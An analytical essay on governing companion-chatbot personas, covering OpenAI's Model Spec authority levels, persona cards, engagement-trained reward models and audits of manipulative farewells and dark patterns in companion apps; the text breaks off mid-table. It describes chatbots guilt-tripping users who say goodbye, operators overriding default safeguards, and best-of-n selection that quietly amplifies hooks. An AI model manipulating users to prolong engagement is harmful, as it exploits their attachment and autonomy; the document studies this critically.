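# Governing chatbot behaviour when anyone can give a model a new persona

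## Background: the supply chain behind a chatbot character

A chatbot character is a consistent personality that software presents in conversation, such as a patient tutor, a sarcastic friend, a romantic partner or a figure from a novel. The words come from a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Several parties usually shape the character. A model developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, trains the model. An operator, whoever runs a chatbot product for the public, gives the model a name, a history and a way of speaking, and builds an app around it. Sometimes users write the character themselves. Model developers also run their own products, such as ChatGPT, but the same model can be used for many characters that its developer never saw.

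Model developers publish commitments about how their models behave, including not manipulating people. They implement these commitments through behavioural safeguards, which are trained dispositions, written rules or filters that limit how a model treats its users. Whether a safeguard applies to a given user depends on which part of the product contains it and who can change that part.

### From text predictor to assistant

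The developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what each character knows and wants. After training on millions of such texts, a base model can produce a huge range of characters, which researchers call personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more precisely as the set of traits, values and habits of style that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, provided their values stay the same.

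A developer can get a base model to act as an assistant by formatting the input as a transcript between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model fill in the Assistant's lines. Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make helpful and accurate replies more likely in those lines and harmful ones less likely. Developers add most trained safeguards at this stage. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as refining one of the many characters that the base model can already produce, though they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains.

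*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions in a model's internal activity, early in pre-training, that correspond to character traits. Pushing along those same directions in the finished, post-trained model still changed the same traits. So if the safeguard is the Assistant's good character, it is probably stored in the same weights that can produce characters who lack it.

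### From assistant to character

The easiest way to replace the Assistant with another character is to write instructions. An operator puts standing instructions in the system prompt, which comes before the user's messages in the model's input. Hobbyists use character cards, short texts that give a character's name, history, temperament and way of speaking. SillyTavern, a free program for chatting with language models, is built around these cards. According to its documentation page *API Connections*, the program combines the chat so far, the character description and any background notes into one prompt and sends it to the model. If the user swaps the card, the next reply comes from a different character, though the model hasn't changed.

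Commercial products do the same thing with more components. Tolan, a voice companion made by Portola, runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *How Tolan builds voice-first AI with GPT‑5.1* (2026), the app rebuilds the model's entire input on every turn from a summary of recent messages, a persona card, memories retrieved from a database, guidance on tone and live signals from the app. A science fiction writer on staff drafts each character's starting traits. A separate process tracks the mood of the conversation and adjusts the delivery, and a nightly job deletes trivial memories, such as the user drinking coffee that day, and resolves contradictions.

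Portola says GPT-5.1 follows these layered instructions more faithfully than earlier models did, and next-day user retention rose by more than 20% after the new personas went live. The model would presumably follow any persona just as faithfully. A model that stays playful and grounded over a long conversation because the card specifies those traits will also stay clingy if the card specifies that, unless its training prevents it.

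An operator with access to the weights can go further and train the character in. *Open Character Training* (2025) did this for eleven personas on three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B), whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The researchers wrote a "constitution" for each character by hand, trained the model on pairs of responses to favour the one in character, and then trained it on synthetic introspective text. They started from versions that the developers had already post-trained as assistants, so each new character was added on top of the assistant character, in the same weights.

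Instructions, memory, settings and extra training of this kind together make up the persona layer.

### Where a safeguard can sit

| Layer | Who controls it | Safeguards it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after post-training | The model developer; anyone at all, once the weights are public | Trained dispositions, such as refusing some requests or avoiding flattery |
| Filter around the model | Whoever runs the model | Blocking or flagging of messages |
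| System prompt or character card | The operator, sometimes the user | Written rules for the character |
| Memory | The operator, or the user on a home computer | Limits on what the product stores and reuses |
| App | The operator | Age checks, break reminders, links to crisis lines |

In practice, a service may have only some of these layers. SillyTavern's documentation lists DeepSeek's own service as having no moderation, but warns that the models may still refuse certain prompts because of their training. ChatGPT has both kinds of protection. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes retraining the model to respond better to distress, adding break reminders, and rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. The retraining is part of the weights, but the reminders and rerouting belong to ChatGPT, so an operator who builds on an OpenAI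 model would have to supply its own.

An app can also bypass the model. For an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) built a companion on GPT-4 and had participants chat with it for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Some of them received a reply that began "I exist solely for you". The researchers had picked that line in advance, so nothing in GPT-4's training could have prevented it.

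### Content and conduct

A safeguard on content limits what material a model produces. Refusing to describe how to build a weapon is the standard case, and a reviewer can usually judge the answer by reading it once, because the harm is in the text. A safeguard on conduct limits how the chatbot treats the person it is talking to: no guilt for leaving, for instance. (Some failures are both, such as encouraging a suicidal user.)

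Conduct is harder to define because the same words can be harmless in one context and manipulative in another. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is an ordinary remark between friends, but De Freitas and colleagues class it as a manipulation tactic when a companion chatbot (one offered for an ongoing personal, emotional or romantic relationship) produces it in reply to a goodbye. A filter that scans for dangerous words would not catch it. An engagement-maximizing persona, meaning a character written or trained to prolong use or increase spending regardless of the user's interests, can therefore obey every content rule its model developer has set.

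How well people can recognise bad conduct when they look for it depends a lot on how narrow the question is. De Freitas and colleagues sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps and sorted the replies into six tactics, such as implying that the chatbot would suffer if abandoned. On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps were manipulative; the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The two coders agreed almost perfectly, with scores between 0.91 and 1 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But they examined only one moment, the goodbye, using definitions they had drawn up after reading the replies, and they left out the responses they disagreed on.

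Broader judgements are less consistent. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether model responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable or undesirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% if they had answered by tossing coins.

Rarity adds to the trouble, at least for general-purpose products. OpenAI estimates that 0.03% of ChatGPT messages indicate potentially heightened emotional attachment. That is 300 in a million. Suppose a detector caught all 300 and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest: it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and only some 3% of its flags would be right. (The estimate concerns signs of attachment, which are a different thing from misconduct by the chatbot. In the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited, misconduct at the point of farewell was common enough to find by hand.)

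JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, recommends that laws target design features rather than content, and lists "weak disengagement mechanisms" among the risky features. It also concedes that some of these features have good uses. Follow-up questions can teach someone to use a chatbot well, or keep them talking for hours. A conduct rule seems enforceable roughly to the extent that it specifies a behaviour and when the rule applies. Anyone with an account can test "no appeals to guilt after the user says goodbye", whereas testing "do not foster unhealthy dependence" would take weeks of conversation and considerable clinical judgement.

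### Personality and personalization

*Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), a brief for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, distinguishes personality from personalization, which public debate tends to confuse. Personality is the human-like character built into the product, including its tone, its style of communication and sometimes a whole backstory. For example, "Monday", a custom version of ChatGPT, can be moody with a user without knowing anything about them. Personalization adapts the system to one user's preferences, behaviour, history or context, as when Meta AI remembers that someone is vegan and adjusts its recipe suggestions.

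A character's personality and its stored memories of a user raise different legal questions and need different checks. Stored personal details bring in privacy and data protection law, while the early American lawsuits over chatbots' human-like influence have rested more on negligence and product liability. An inspector can examine a product's personality from a new account, much as De Freitas and colleagues did. They opened new accounts or new conversations each time and said goodbye after four exchanges, so their figures describe how the apps respond to near-strangers. A new account can't show how the same character would behave with six months of memories about a lonely user.

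Many products mix the two. Tolan's characters start with a fixed set of traits and then evolve alongside the user. Berrick and Gray expect the combination to be riskier than personality alone, because remembered details can give users the false impression that the system understands and cares for them.

### Four deployments

Who could enforce a safeguard depends heavily on where the model runs. Four deployments cover the range.

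1. **An app that calls a closed model through an API.** An API is the interface through which an operator sends text to a model that stays on the model developer's servers. Tolan works this way. Portola writes the character and keeps the memories, but every reply comes from OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI can set terms and cut off access.

2. **An app in a store that runs an open-weight model on its own servers.** Here the operator holds a copy of the weights and can retrain them, and the model developer has no part in the conversation. Character.AI, a large companion service, moved in this direction. Its chief executive told Wired that it had given up its founders' ambition to build artificial general intelligence and relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, as Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* recounts. Such an operator still needs the app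 store to reach its users, and usually a payment firm to charge them.

3. **A website where users attach any model they like.** The site supplies the chat window and perhaps a library of characters; the user supplies the connection to a model. SillyTavern has the same division of labour, although it is software that people install on their own computers. The site's operator need not run any model, and the firm that does run it may have only an individual customer's account to go on.

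4. **A person running an altered model at home.** SillyTavern's documentation puts the download at 5 to 50 gigabytes and suggests a gaming graphics card with at least 6 gigabytes of memory. Local models cost nothing to use and have no content filter, and most are weaker than the cloud services. The user is also the operator. The only outside party left is the model host, a site that stores open-weight models for download or runs them for customers, and its part ends when the download does.

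Outsiders can find it hard to tell even the first two apart. In AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), researchers at Trinity College Dublin examined five companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) and found that none disclosed which language models it used. In 2023, Replika's terms stated that the company hosted and trained its own models, but by March 2026 they referred to third-party models and providers. A user, a regulator or the developer of the underlying model would struggle to work out whose commitments, if any, applied to a given conversation.

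A new character card takes minutes to write, and in three of the four deployments the persona can sit on weights that the model developer no longer controls. If a persona is that easy to replace, which safeguards can anyone still require, and of whom? The possible points of control, where someone in the supply chain can set a condition and enforce it, are these: the model developer and its API terms, the model host, the app store, the payment firm, the laws that bind operators, and the courts that assign liability. Each also raises the question of who could check compliance, since the safeguards most at stake concern conduct and most of the evidence is in private conversations.

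## What model developers promise, and for which products

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly states how the company intends its models to behave, both in its own products and in apps that other firms build on its API. It covers emotional reliance and farewells, and it assigns most rules a level that determines who may switch them off. Anyone can therefore work out which rules a line in a companion chatbot's instructions would override.

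OpenAI revises the document every few months. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in September, October and December 2025, and most recently on 18 August 2026. The October update added the section on emotional reliance. The December update added principles for users under 18, and the August update, among other changes, clarified what relational behaviour is appropriate with teenagers. OpenAI's summaries of the last two updates mention no change to the levels of authority or to the rules on adults' emotional reliance, so the October wording is probably still a good guide to both.

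### Five levels of authority

Like the rules, every message the model receives has a level of authority. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. OpenAI calls its API customers "developers", so an operator's system prompt, including any persona, sits at the developer level, above anything the user types and below the rules that OpenAI reserves for itself.

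| Level | Who can override a rule at this level | Rules that bear on a chatbot's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody; even OpenAI's own system messages cannot | No relationship that undermines the user's human ties; no encouragement of self-harm or delusions |
| System | OpenAI | Obey applicable law; no erotica outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts |
| Developer | OpenAI or the operator | Give information on medical, legal and financial matters, but no definitive advice |
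| User | OpenAI, the operator or the user, by explicit instruction | Do not lie or flatter; do not pretend to be human or to have feelings; answer a goodbye with a goodbye |
| Guideline | Any of them, even by implication | Keep a professional tone; express uncertainty |

A hint is enough to override a guideline. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. Overriding a user-level rule requires an explicit instruction. A character card that describes a scheming ex-lover would change the tone of the replies, but it shouldn't by itself allow the model to lie about what a subscription costs. The operator has to write that permission explicitly. Since this takes only one sentence, the user-level rules mainly protect people from operators who haven't thought about the matter.

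OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) groups the root and system levels as "hard rules" and treats everything below them as a default. OpenAI keeps the hard rules few because it expects AI to become basic infrastructure, like the internet, and wants to impose only what the whole range of people building on it needs. Most root rules concern catastrophic or physical harm, lawbreaking, and attempts to undermine the hierarchy. Much of what governs how a chatbot treats its user is set at lower levels.

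### Promises for every product and promises for ChatGPT

OpenAI lists its "red-line principles" before the rules and divides them by product. One group covers all deployments of its models and includes a promise not to let anyone use the models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

The other group covers first-party products such as ChatGPT, where OpenAI promises easy access to safety-critical information, openness about the important rules behind the model's behaviour, and that customization will never override a principle above guideline level. OpenAI encourages API customers to follow these principles, "though we do not require it", because they may not make sense in every case. Its usage policies still apply to those customers. It adds that users who want a transparent experience can always get one from OpenAI's own products. On paper, then, the rule against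 pretending to have feelings is firm in ChatGPT but optional in an app like Tolan.

It is less clear whom the ChatGPT promise restrains. Users can explicitly override user-level rules in ChatGPT too (one of OpenAI's examples is a balding professor who asks for a roast), so "customization" must mean something narrower than any instruction. In its 2026 account, OpenAI describes the promise as a commitment about its own conduct, namely that it will not deliberately use system messages in first-party products to compromise objectivity or related principles. A custom GPT, an extension that an outsider builds inside ChatGPT, falls somewhere between a user's instructions and OpenAI's own system messages. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to resist third-party customization that would bias the information users rely on to form opinions, but it has no matching statement about feigned feelings or clingy farewells.

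The ban on manipulation applies more broadly but is less specific. OpenAI doesn't define manipulation, and the ban appears in an overview written mainly for human readers, so it is a company commitment with no authority level attached. Among the instructions to the model, the only root-level section with manipulation in its title concerns political views. Another passage forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", for instance by psychological manipulation. OpenAI does allow some steering on an operator's behalf. In one example, a shop instructs its assistant to steer customers away from competitors' products and towards its own, and OpenAI marks the reply that does so as compliant.

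"All deployments" is also hard for OpenAI to guarantee, because it gives some models away. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and it can neither watch nor stop what others do with their copies. The Model Spec doesn't cover apps that run on other companies' models, such as DeepSeek or Llama.

### Reliance, time, honesty and age

The strongest rules are on emotional reliance. The section "Respect real-world ties" is at root level, so it applies to API operators and their personas as much as to ChatGPT. It prohibits the model from entering any relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions", and from escalating emotional closeness on its own initiative. In OpenAI's example, a user mentions feeling a little lonely tonight. The model may offer to talk, but it violates the rule if it replies that it wishes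 it could hold the user and that talking to them makes it so happy.

A romantic companion would normally say things like this, so a strict reading of this section would rule out many such products. OpenAI evidently had them in mind, since the rule applies even if the user perceives the assistant as a companion. But the ban on escalation covers only closeness that the model initiates, and none of the section's examples involves an operator who has given the model a romantic persona.

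OpenAI's promise about time on site covers only its own aims. In 2026 OpenAI said the root-level section "No other objectives" commits it to optimizing responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". (The October 2025 text of that section mentions revenue but not time, so OpenAI seems to have added the point about time later.) The section bars the model from pursuing goals beyond those its applicable instructions entail, but an operator's instruction to keep people talking is an applicable instruction unless a higher-level rule overrides it.

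Honesty about being an AI is only a user-level default. OpenAI gives the example of Fred, a bot whose operator doesn't want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. If a user asks directly, the compliant reply is that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. OpenAI says the model should comply "without trying to police the truth", though misleading people with the output may breach OpenAI's usage policies. Fred still admits to being a bot, and OpenAI gives no example in which an operator tells the model to claim to be human. Going by the levels alone, the model would follow that instruction unless the law required disclosure, since obeying applicable law is a system-level rule.

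OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments for users under 18: putting teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline relationships, treating teenagers as neither children nor adults, and being transparent. Among other things, the model should refuse sexualized or violent immersive roleplay with them. OpenAI classes these principles as hard rules, which no operator can override, but it frames them around ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17, so it is unclear whether they apply to other products.

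They also depend on someone knowing the user's age. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves people into a separate version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates they are under 18. In December 2025, OpenAI planned to treat users whose age was in doubt as minors. An app built on the API has no such estimate unless its operator supplies one. Without one, the model can apply the rule only if the teenager reveals their age in conversation.

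### "When the user says goodbye, say you will be hurt"

Suppose the operator of a companion app built on OpenAI's API puts that sentence in the app's system prompt, and a user writes that she is going to bed and will talk tomorrow.

Without the operator's instruction, OpenAI wants the model to say goodbye when the user does. Even asking whether she needs anything else counts as a violation, because it ignores what she has just said. That rule is user-level, as are the rules against lying and against pretending to have feelings. The operator's instruction overrides all three because it explicitly contradicts them and comes from a higher level. Under these rules alone, it would also override the user's own request for the character to stop. OpenAI gives the parallel example of a maths tutor whose operator has forbidden it to give away solutions. The tutor should keep withholding them when a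 pupil tells it to ignore its previous instructions.

At the system level, only a law or a message inserted by OpenAI could rule out the plaintive line at bedtime. The remaining test is the root-level section on real-world ties, which does not settle the question. One such line hardly undermines anyone's capacity for human relationships, but the user did nothing to invite a declaration of hurt, and it resembles the reply that OpenAI condemns in the lonely-user example.

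Two further provisions favour refusal. A higher rule overrides an instruction that conflicts with its intent, even if the instruction complies with its wording, and OpenAI says the section is meant to discourage language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI also wants the document's preamble used to help resolve ambiguities, which arguably brings in the ban on manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues would class the line as manipulative, and an operator who serves it to every user at every farewell is presumably manipulating people at scale.

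The model should probably leave out the line and wish the user good night. But this depends on a judgement about the operator's purpose, which may not be clear from the system prompt.

Small changes to the facts can make the answer clear. Suppose the user says she is giving up on her friends, and the operator has told the character to agree that people let you down and to tell her she can rely on it instead. The root rule clearly forbids this, and OpenAI gives almost the same reply as an example of a violation. If she is writing a play and asks for a heartbroken farewell, the model can write one, because nobody expects the line to be true.

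OpenAI acknowledges that in API applications the model cannot determine whether there is an end user distinct from the operator. A hobbyist who connects SillyTavern to her own OpenAI account is both operator and user, and the instruction for her character to be hurt may be part of a story she is writing for herself. In a commercial app, the same instruction would shape replies to thousands of people who never saw it.

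Those people also couldn't count on finding out by asking the model. By default, it should keep the wording of an operator's instructions private. If the instructions materially change how it responds, it should avoid misleading the user about that, and may have to acknowledge a conflict in broad terms. The operator can prevent even this disclosure by marking the instructions confidential, and the model then shouldn't confirm or deny that they exist.

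### From written rules to trained models

Even where OpenAI's Model Spec is clear, a given model may not follow it. OpenAI aims to write the document up to three months ahead of its current models, and it gives several reasons for the mismatch. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and no training process covers every situation. A model can also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in an unfamiliar situation. A companion persona that an operator has just created could easily present the model with such a situation.

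To measure the gap, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals alongside its 2026 account, a small set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's assertions as possible. OpenAI charts compliance section by section for successive models and interprets the results as real, broad improvement, though it attributes a small part of the gain to judging older models by newer rules. It had published early adherence results the year before, with *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. A small set of examples can catch a rule that training has missed altogether, but it is less suited to cases like the goodbye line, where the right answer depends on the persona, the user and the operator's purpose.

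OpenAI has put the document in the public domain, so another developer could adopt it as it stands. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), an outside review, criticised the constitution Anthropic then used for its Claude models for leaving the model to balance competing principles, which left the intended behaviour unspecified where values conflicted. In January 2026 Anthropic announced a replacement for its general-access Claude models. The new constitution gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

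OpenAI argues that rules should be spelled out because people can't debate unwritten ones. If the only instruction is to be helpful and safe, it says, the model makes all the decisions. The goodbye line suggests that detailed rules don't settle every case either, but they do let an outsider see which sentence is in dispute.

That benefit lasts only as long as the published text is the real one. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that without a commitment to keep the full document public, a company could keep the true version secret the following year without breaking a promise. OpenAI has since partly addressed this. It says the public version may omit some details but is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends, and it promises further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour. The second promise is one of those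 that cover only first-party products.

### How much freedom operators should have

OpenAI deliberately gives operators "broad latitude". It says it trusts that operators who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will do worse in an open market. It also writes that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would end up adjudicating morality on a very broad scale.

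Another, more practical argument is that many worthwhile chatbots break the defaults. A suspect in a detective game has to lie, and a character in an interactive novel has to claim feelings. A language tutor playing a rude waiter would be useless if it kept stepping out of character to be courteous. The Model Spec allows all of this because it places the relevant rules at levels that operators can override.

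The argument from competition seems weakest for companion chatbots. People get annoyed and go elsewhere when a chatbot refuses to discuss sport, but one that sounds hurt when they leave may keep them. De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative farewells in most of the apps they audited, which would be unlikely if these farewells reliably lost companies business.

OpenAI's defence of explicit overrides has a similar weakness. OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any change to a user-level default "transparent and legible". This is true when the user gives the instruction, but when an operator gives it, the change may be legible only to the operator. OpenAI concedes this in an example where an operator has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. It marks the one-sided answer as compliant, but notes that the user may not know that the operator has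 changed the default. Users can switch to ChatGPT for a transparent experience, but only if they suspect that they need to.

Most good uses of operator freedom involve fiction the user has knowingly chosen, while the bad ones involve influence the user doesn't know about. The authority levels don't distinguish between the two. Operators outrank users, so an operator can waive on a user's behalf any rule the user could waive, and there is no level for rules that only the user may lift. With such a level, a user could ask for a character that misses them, but an operator couldn't impose one on everybody else.

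Such a level would be hard to enforce from inside the model. Operators can send the API any sequence of messages, including ones labelled as the user's, so an operator could forge the request. To detect this, OpenAI would have to check the operator's account, not just the conversation.

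## How a third party builds a character that keeps people talking

A companion service needs a chat window, a model, a set of characters and some memory of its users, and anyone can get all four ready-made. For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a service like Character.AI that they could monitor for research. They used ChatbotUI, a free open-source chat interface, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 500 popular characters from a third-party directory of Character.AI characters. All 102 participants had used such companions before, and after a week of use, 93 of them rated the service at least as good as they had expected.

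Commercial operators can be just as small. Noé Campo, who works alone in Paris, built the companion site Seewa AI in three weeks, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). A few months after its launch in March 2026, it had nearly 400 users and earned roughly $100 a month. Minh Luong ran a similar site, OpenCharacter, alone from London until he sold it. He says it now has 100,000 users.

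### The model, the card and the memory

The operator first chooses a model, and a small one may be enough. In 2023 the companion app Chai, which already had millions of users, ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model with only 6 billion parameters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai's developer, Chai Research, gave GPT-J extra training on novels because training on ordinary conversations had made the replies bland. Chai Research now reports revenue of $70 million a year and says it began using models with 235 billion parameters in December 2025. Luong let OpenCharacter's users connect any model they liked, and some picked altered open-weight models that would, in his words, "pretty much say anything".

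The next step is to write the character card. Deng and colleagues followed Character.AI's public guide to creating characters and gave each card a backstory, some typical scenarios, and basic attributes such as a name and description. They copied the attributes from the directory and had GPT-5 write the rest, so they got 500 characters without hiring a writer.

The operator doesn't have to write "keep them talking" on the character card. If the card describes a jealous lover who dreads being alone, the model will probably become clingy when the user says goodbye, just by playing the part. Such characters are common enough to form a genre. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companion app Linky has a "Yandere" category, and describes it as veering into possessive, obsessive and violent relationships.

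Memory keeps the character consistent from one day to the next. Deng and colleagues built a service that, like Tolan, kept notes about the persona and retrieved relevant saved text during the conversation. One user they interviewed said that a companion's access to his or her history "connects me to a point where I was a bit calm".

Seewa AI promises users that their chats are encrypted and stay private, but Campo, its operator, told the Bureau that he can read all the stored conversations. He said that users share their daily lives and get attached.

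### Training on whether people reply

Once a service has enough users, its operator can train the system on their behaviour. Irvine and colleagues, most of whom worked at Chai Research, published one of the clearest accounts of how.

Companies usually want to raise retention, for example the share of new users who come back on the thirtieth day. Measuring that takes a month, so Irvine and colleagues looked for faster signals. They mainly used mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session. They also recorded how often users pressed the "retry" button to get a different reply, and how many stars users gave when the app asked for a rating.

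These signals can label every reply as engaging or not, with no need for paid annotators. In the simplest version, a reply counts as engaging if the user sends another message after it. Irvine and colleagues collected 50 million partial conversations with signals of this kind and trained a second, much smaller model on them. This reward model estimates a probability:

R(reply) = P(reply is engaging | the reply and the conversation so far)

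The chatbot then drafts several replies, usually four, and the app sends the one the reward model scores highest. In live tests, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30% compared with the same chatbot without a reward model. More training data helped a great deal. With 24 million examples, even the smallest reward model lengthened conversations by about 50%.

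The simplest label for training a reward model counts a chatbot's reply as a success if the user responds and as a failure if the user leaves. Irvine and colleagues assume that people keep talking because they enjoy the replies, but this label also rewards replies that delay a goodbye. When a user says goodnight, "sleep well" counts as a failure if the user then leaves, while "wait, there's something I never told you" counts as a success if the user asks what. A reward model trained on these labels can learn to score such hooks higher even if nobody intends manipulation.

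The method also works without changing the chatbot's weights, so an operator could in principle use it with a closed model by requesting several replies through the API and showing only the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose a well-behaved model includes a hook in one farewell out of twenty, and the reward model always scores replies with a hook highest. The chance that at least one reply has a hook is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, with four replies and about 34% with eight. The operator would make hooks several times more common without writing any instruction that the model developer could object to.

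Chai Research then trained the chatbot itself. According to its own timeline, in May 2023 it used reinforcement learning to "decrease the probability a chat session ends", and that December it moved from four drafts to eight. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a paper on Chai's system, measures engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. In November 2025 the company began research on larger models with the stated goal of raising users' spending and screen time. It says both rose by 25% when it deployed the models the following month. These figures are the company's own, from a page that also advertises jobs, but they leave little doubt that it was trying to increase the time and money users spent on its app.

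Meta has done something similar with the characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a Llama 3.1 model for these characters. Meta both trained the model and ran the service, so no third party was involved, but Llama 3.1's weights are public and another operator could follow much of the method.

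Meta relied mainly on trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. It also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes or react with a heart. Only two of these signals, continuing and giving a thumbs up, were reliable enough to help select training examples.

Meta tested each new version of the model for seven days on randomly chosen users, measuring "breadth", roughly the share of days on which an average user engages at all, and "depth", the total engagement of those who do. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the version before, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The share of replies that violated a character's instructions also fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

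Version 12 was the exception. Meta's reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, yet depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained the model too hard against an imperfect score, and they now aim to keep that rate below 65%. This limit guards against training that fails to raise engagement, but it wouldn't catch training that raises engagement by making people feel guilty. Meta runs safety classifiers and adversarial testing on each version. But while several of the eleven response metrics that Nie and colleagues list as most significant measure preachiness or needless refusals, none measures whether people stay longer than they meant to.

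### Paywalls, points and messages to absent users

Much of what keeps people on a companion app happens outside the model. Campo allows ten free messages a day on Seewa AI and then charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month. "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible," he told the Bureau. Users can choose a custom character's physical traits for free, but must pay when they click "create". If someone hasn't replied for several days, an automated system sends an email based on their last conversation. Campo's example, "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?", requires only a timer and a stored detail from that conversation.

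Dennis Colley, another small operator, runs HereHaven from Canada and gives everyone unlimited free messages but charges for longer replies and extra personas. Luong said the impetus in the business was to "just maximise engagement". The average OpenCharacter user spent about half an hour a day on the site, and the top 1% spent three to four hours.

Rauh and colleagues, who work with the Dublin lab that studied which models companion apps disclose, examined how the same five apps keep people using and paying. In November 2025 one researcher followed a three-stage script on each app, signing up, then trying the free features, then buying and cancelling a subscription. Two others independently annotated recordings of the last two stages for dark patterns, which the team defines as interface designs that distort choices or information, intentionally or not, to benefit the designer at the user's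 expense.

They counted 276 across the five apps. Of these, 87 involved missing, unclear or misleading information and 100 involved skewed choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. The other 89 fitted neither group. Many were about money. Paradot told the user it was saving memories of their conversations, then showed an upgrade offer when the user tried to look at those memories. HiWaifu played a full-screen video advert every time the user opened a chat.

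Several features monetise the relationship. Linky, Paradot and Replika assign it a level, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". Replika places the companion's avatar behind the subscription screen, where it responds happily to purchases. All five apps encourage regular visits through daily rewards, messages that express worry about an absent user, or other notifications. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off meant finding at least four settings on two screens.

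Near the end, the researcher told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika's character asked why the researcher wanted to cancel their chats.

Each of those replies is a single message, so they show what can happen but not how often. The counts are also rough, because the two annotators sometimes disagreed about when ordinary marketing becomes a dark pattern, and a full-screen advert counts the same as a small button. The researchers saw each app as a new user does, so they may have missed the more intimate features, which often come later. Still, the audit establishes that all five of these popular apps had such designs, and that a regulator could find them with a phone and a subscription.

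### What happens at the goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied farewells because they are the one moment when a user states plainly that they want to stop. To find out whether people say goodbye to chatbots, they searched three sets of conversations for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained one. The share passed 50% among the longest conversations, so a chatbot that responds manipulatively to farewells will do so most often to its heaviest users.

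In the audit, GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation up to the goodbye, which came from a prepared list. Five apps gave manipulative replies: PolyBuzz 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%.

News reports have given two overall figures for this study, 43% from the paper's August 2025 version and 37.4% from its October version. The October figure is 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000. It excludes the 200 replies from Flourish, a wellness app, none of which were manipulative. Including them would lower the figure to 31%. Excluding Chai as well as Flourish gives 347 out of 800, or 43%, so the older figure may have covered only four of the apps.

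Chai's position is surprising because the company openly trains its models to prolong sessions. It suggests that engagement training doesn't directly lead to clingy farewells, at least after four exchanges with a new user. The audit can't show where the manipulative replies came from. An operator may have written them into the instructions, training may have favoured them, or the model may have been playing a needy character.

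De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults to test whether the tactics work. The first was the GPT-4 chat in which the researchers had picked the replies to a goodbye in advance. Its 1,161 participants received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the audit, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

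| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
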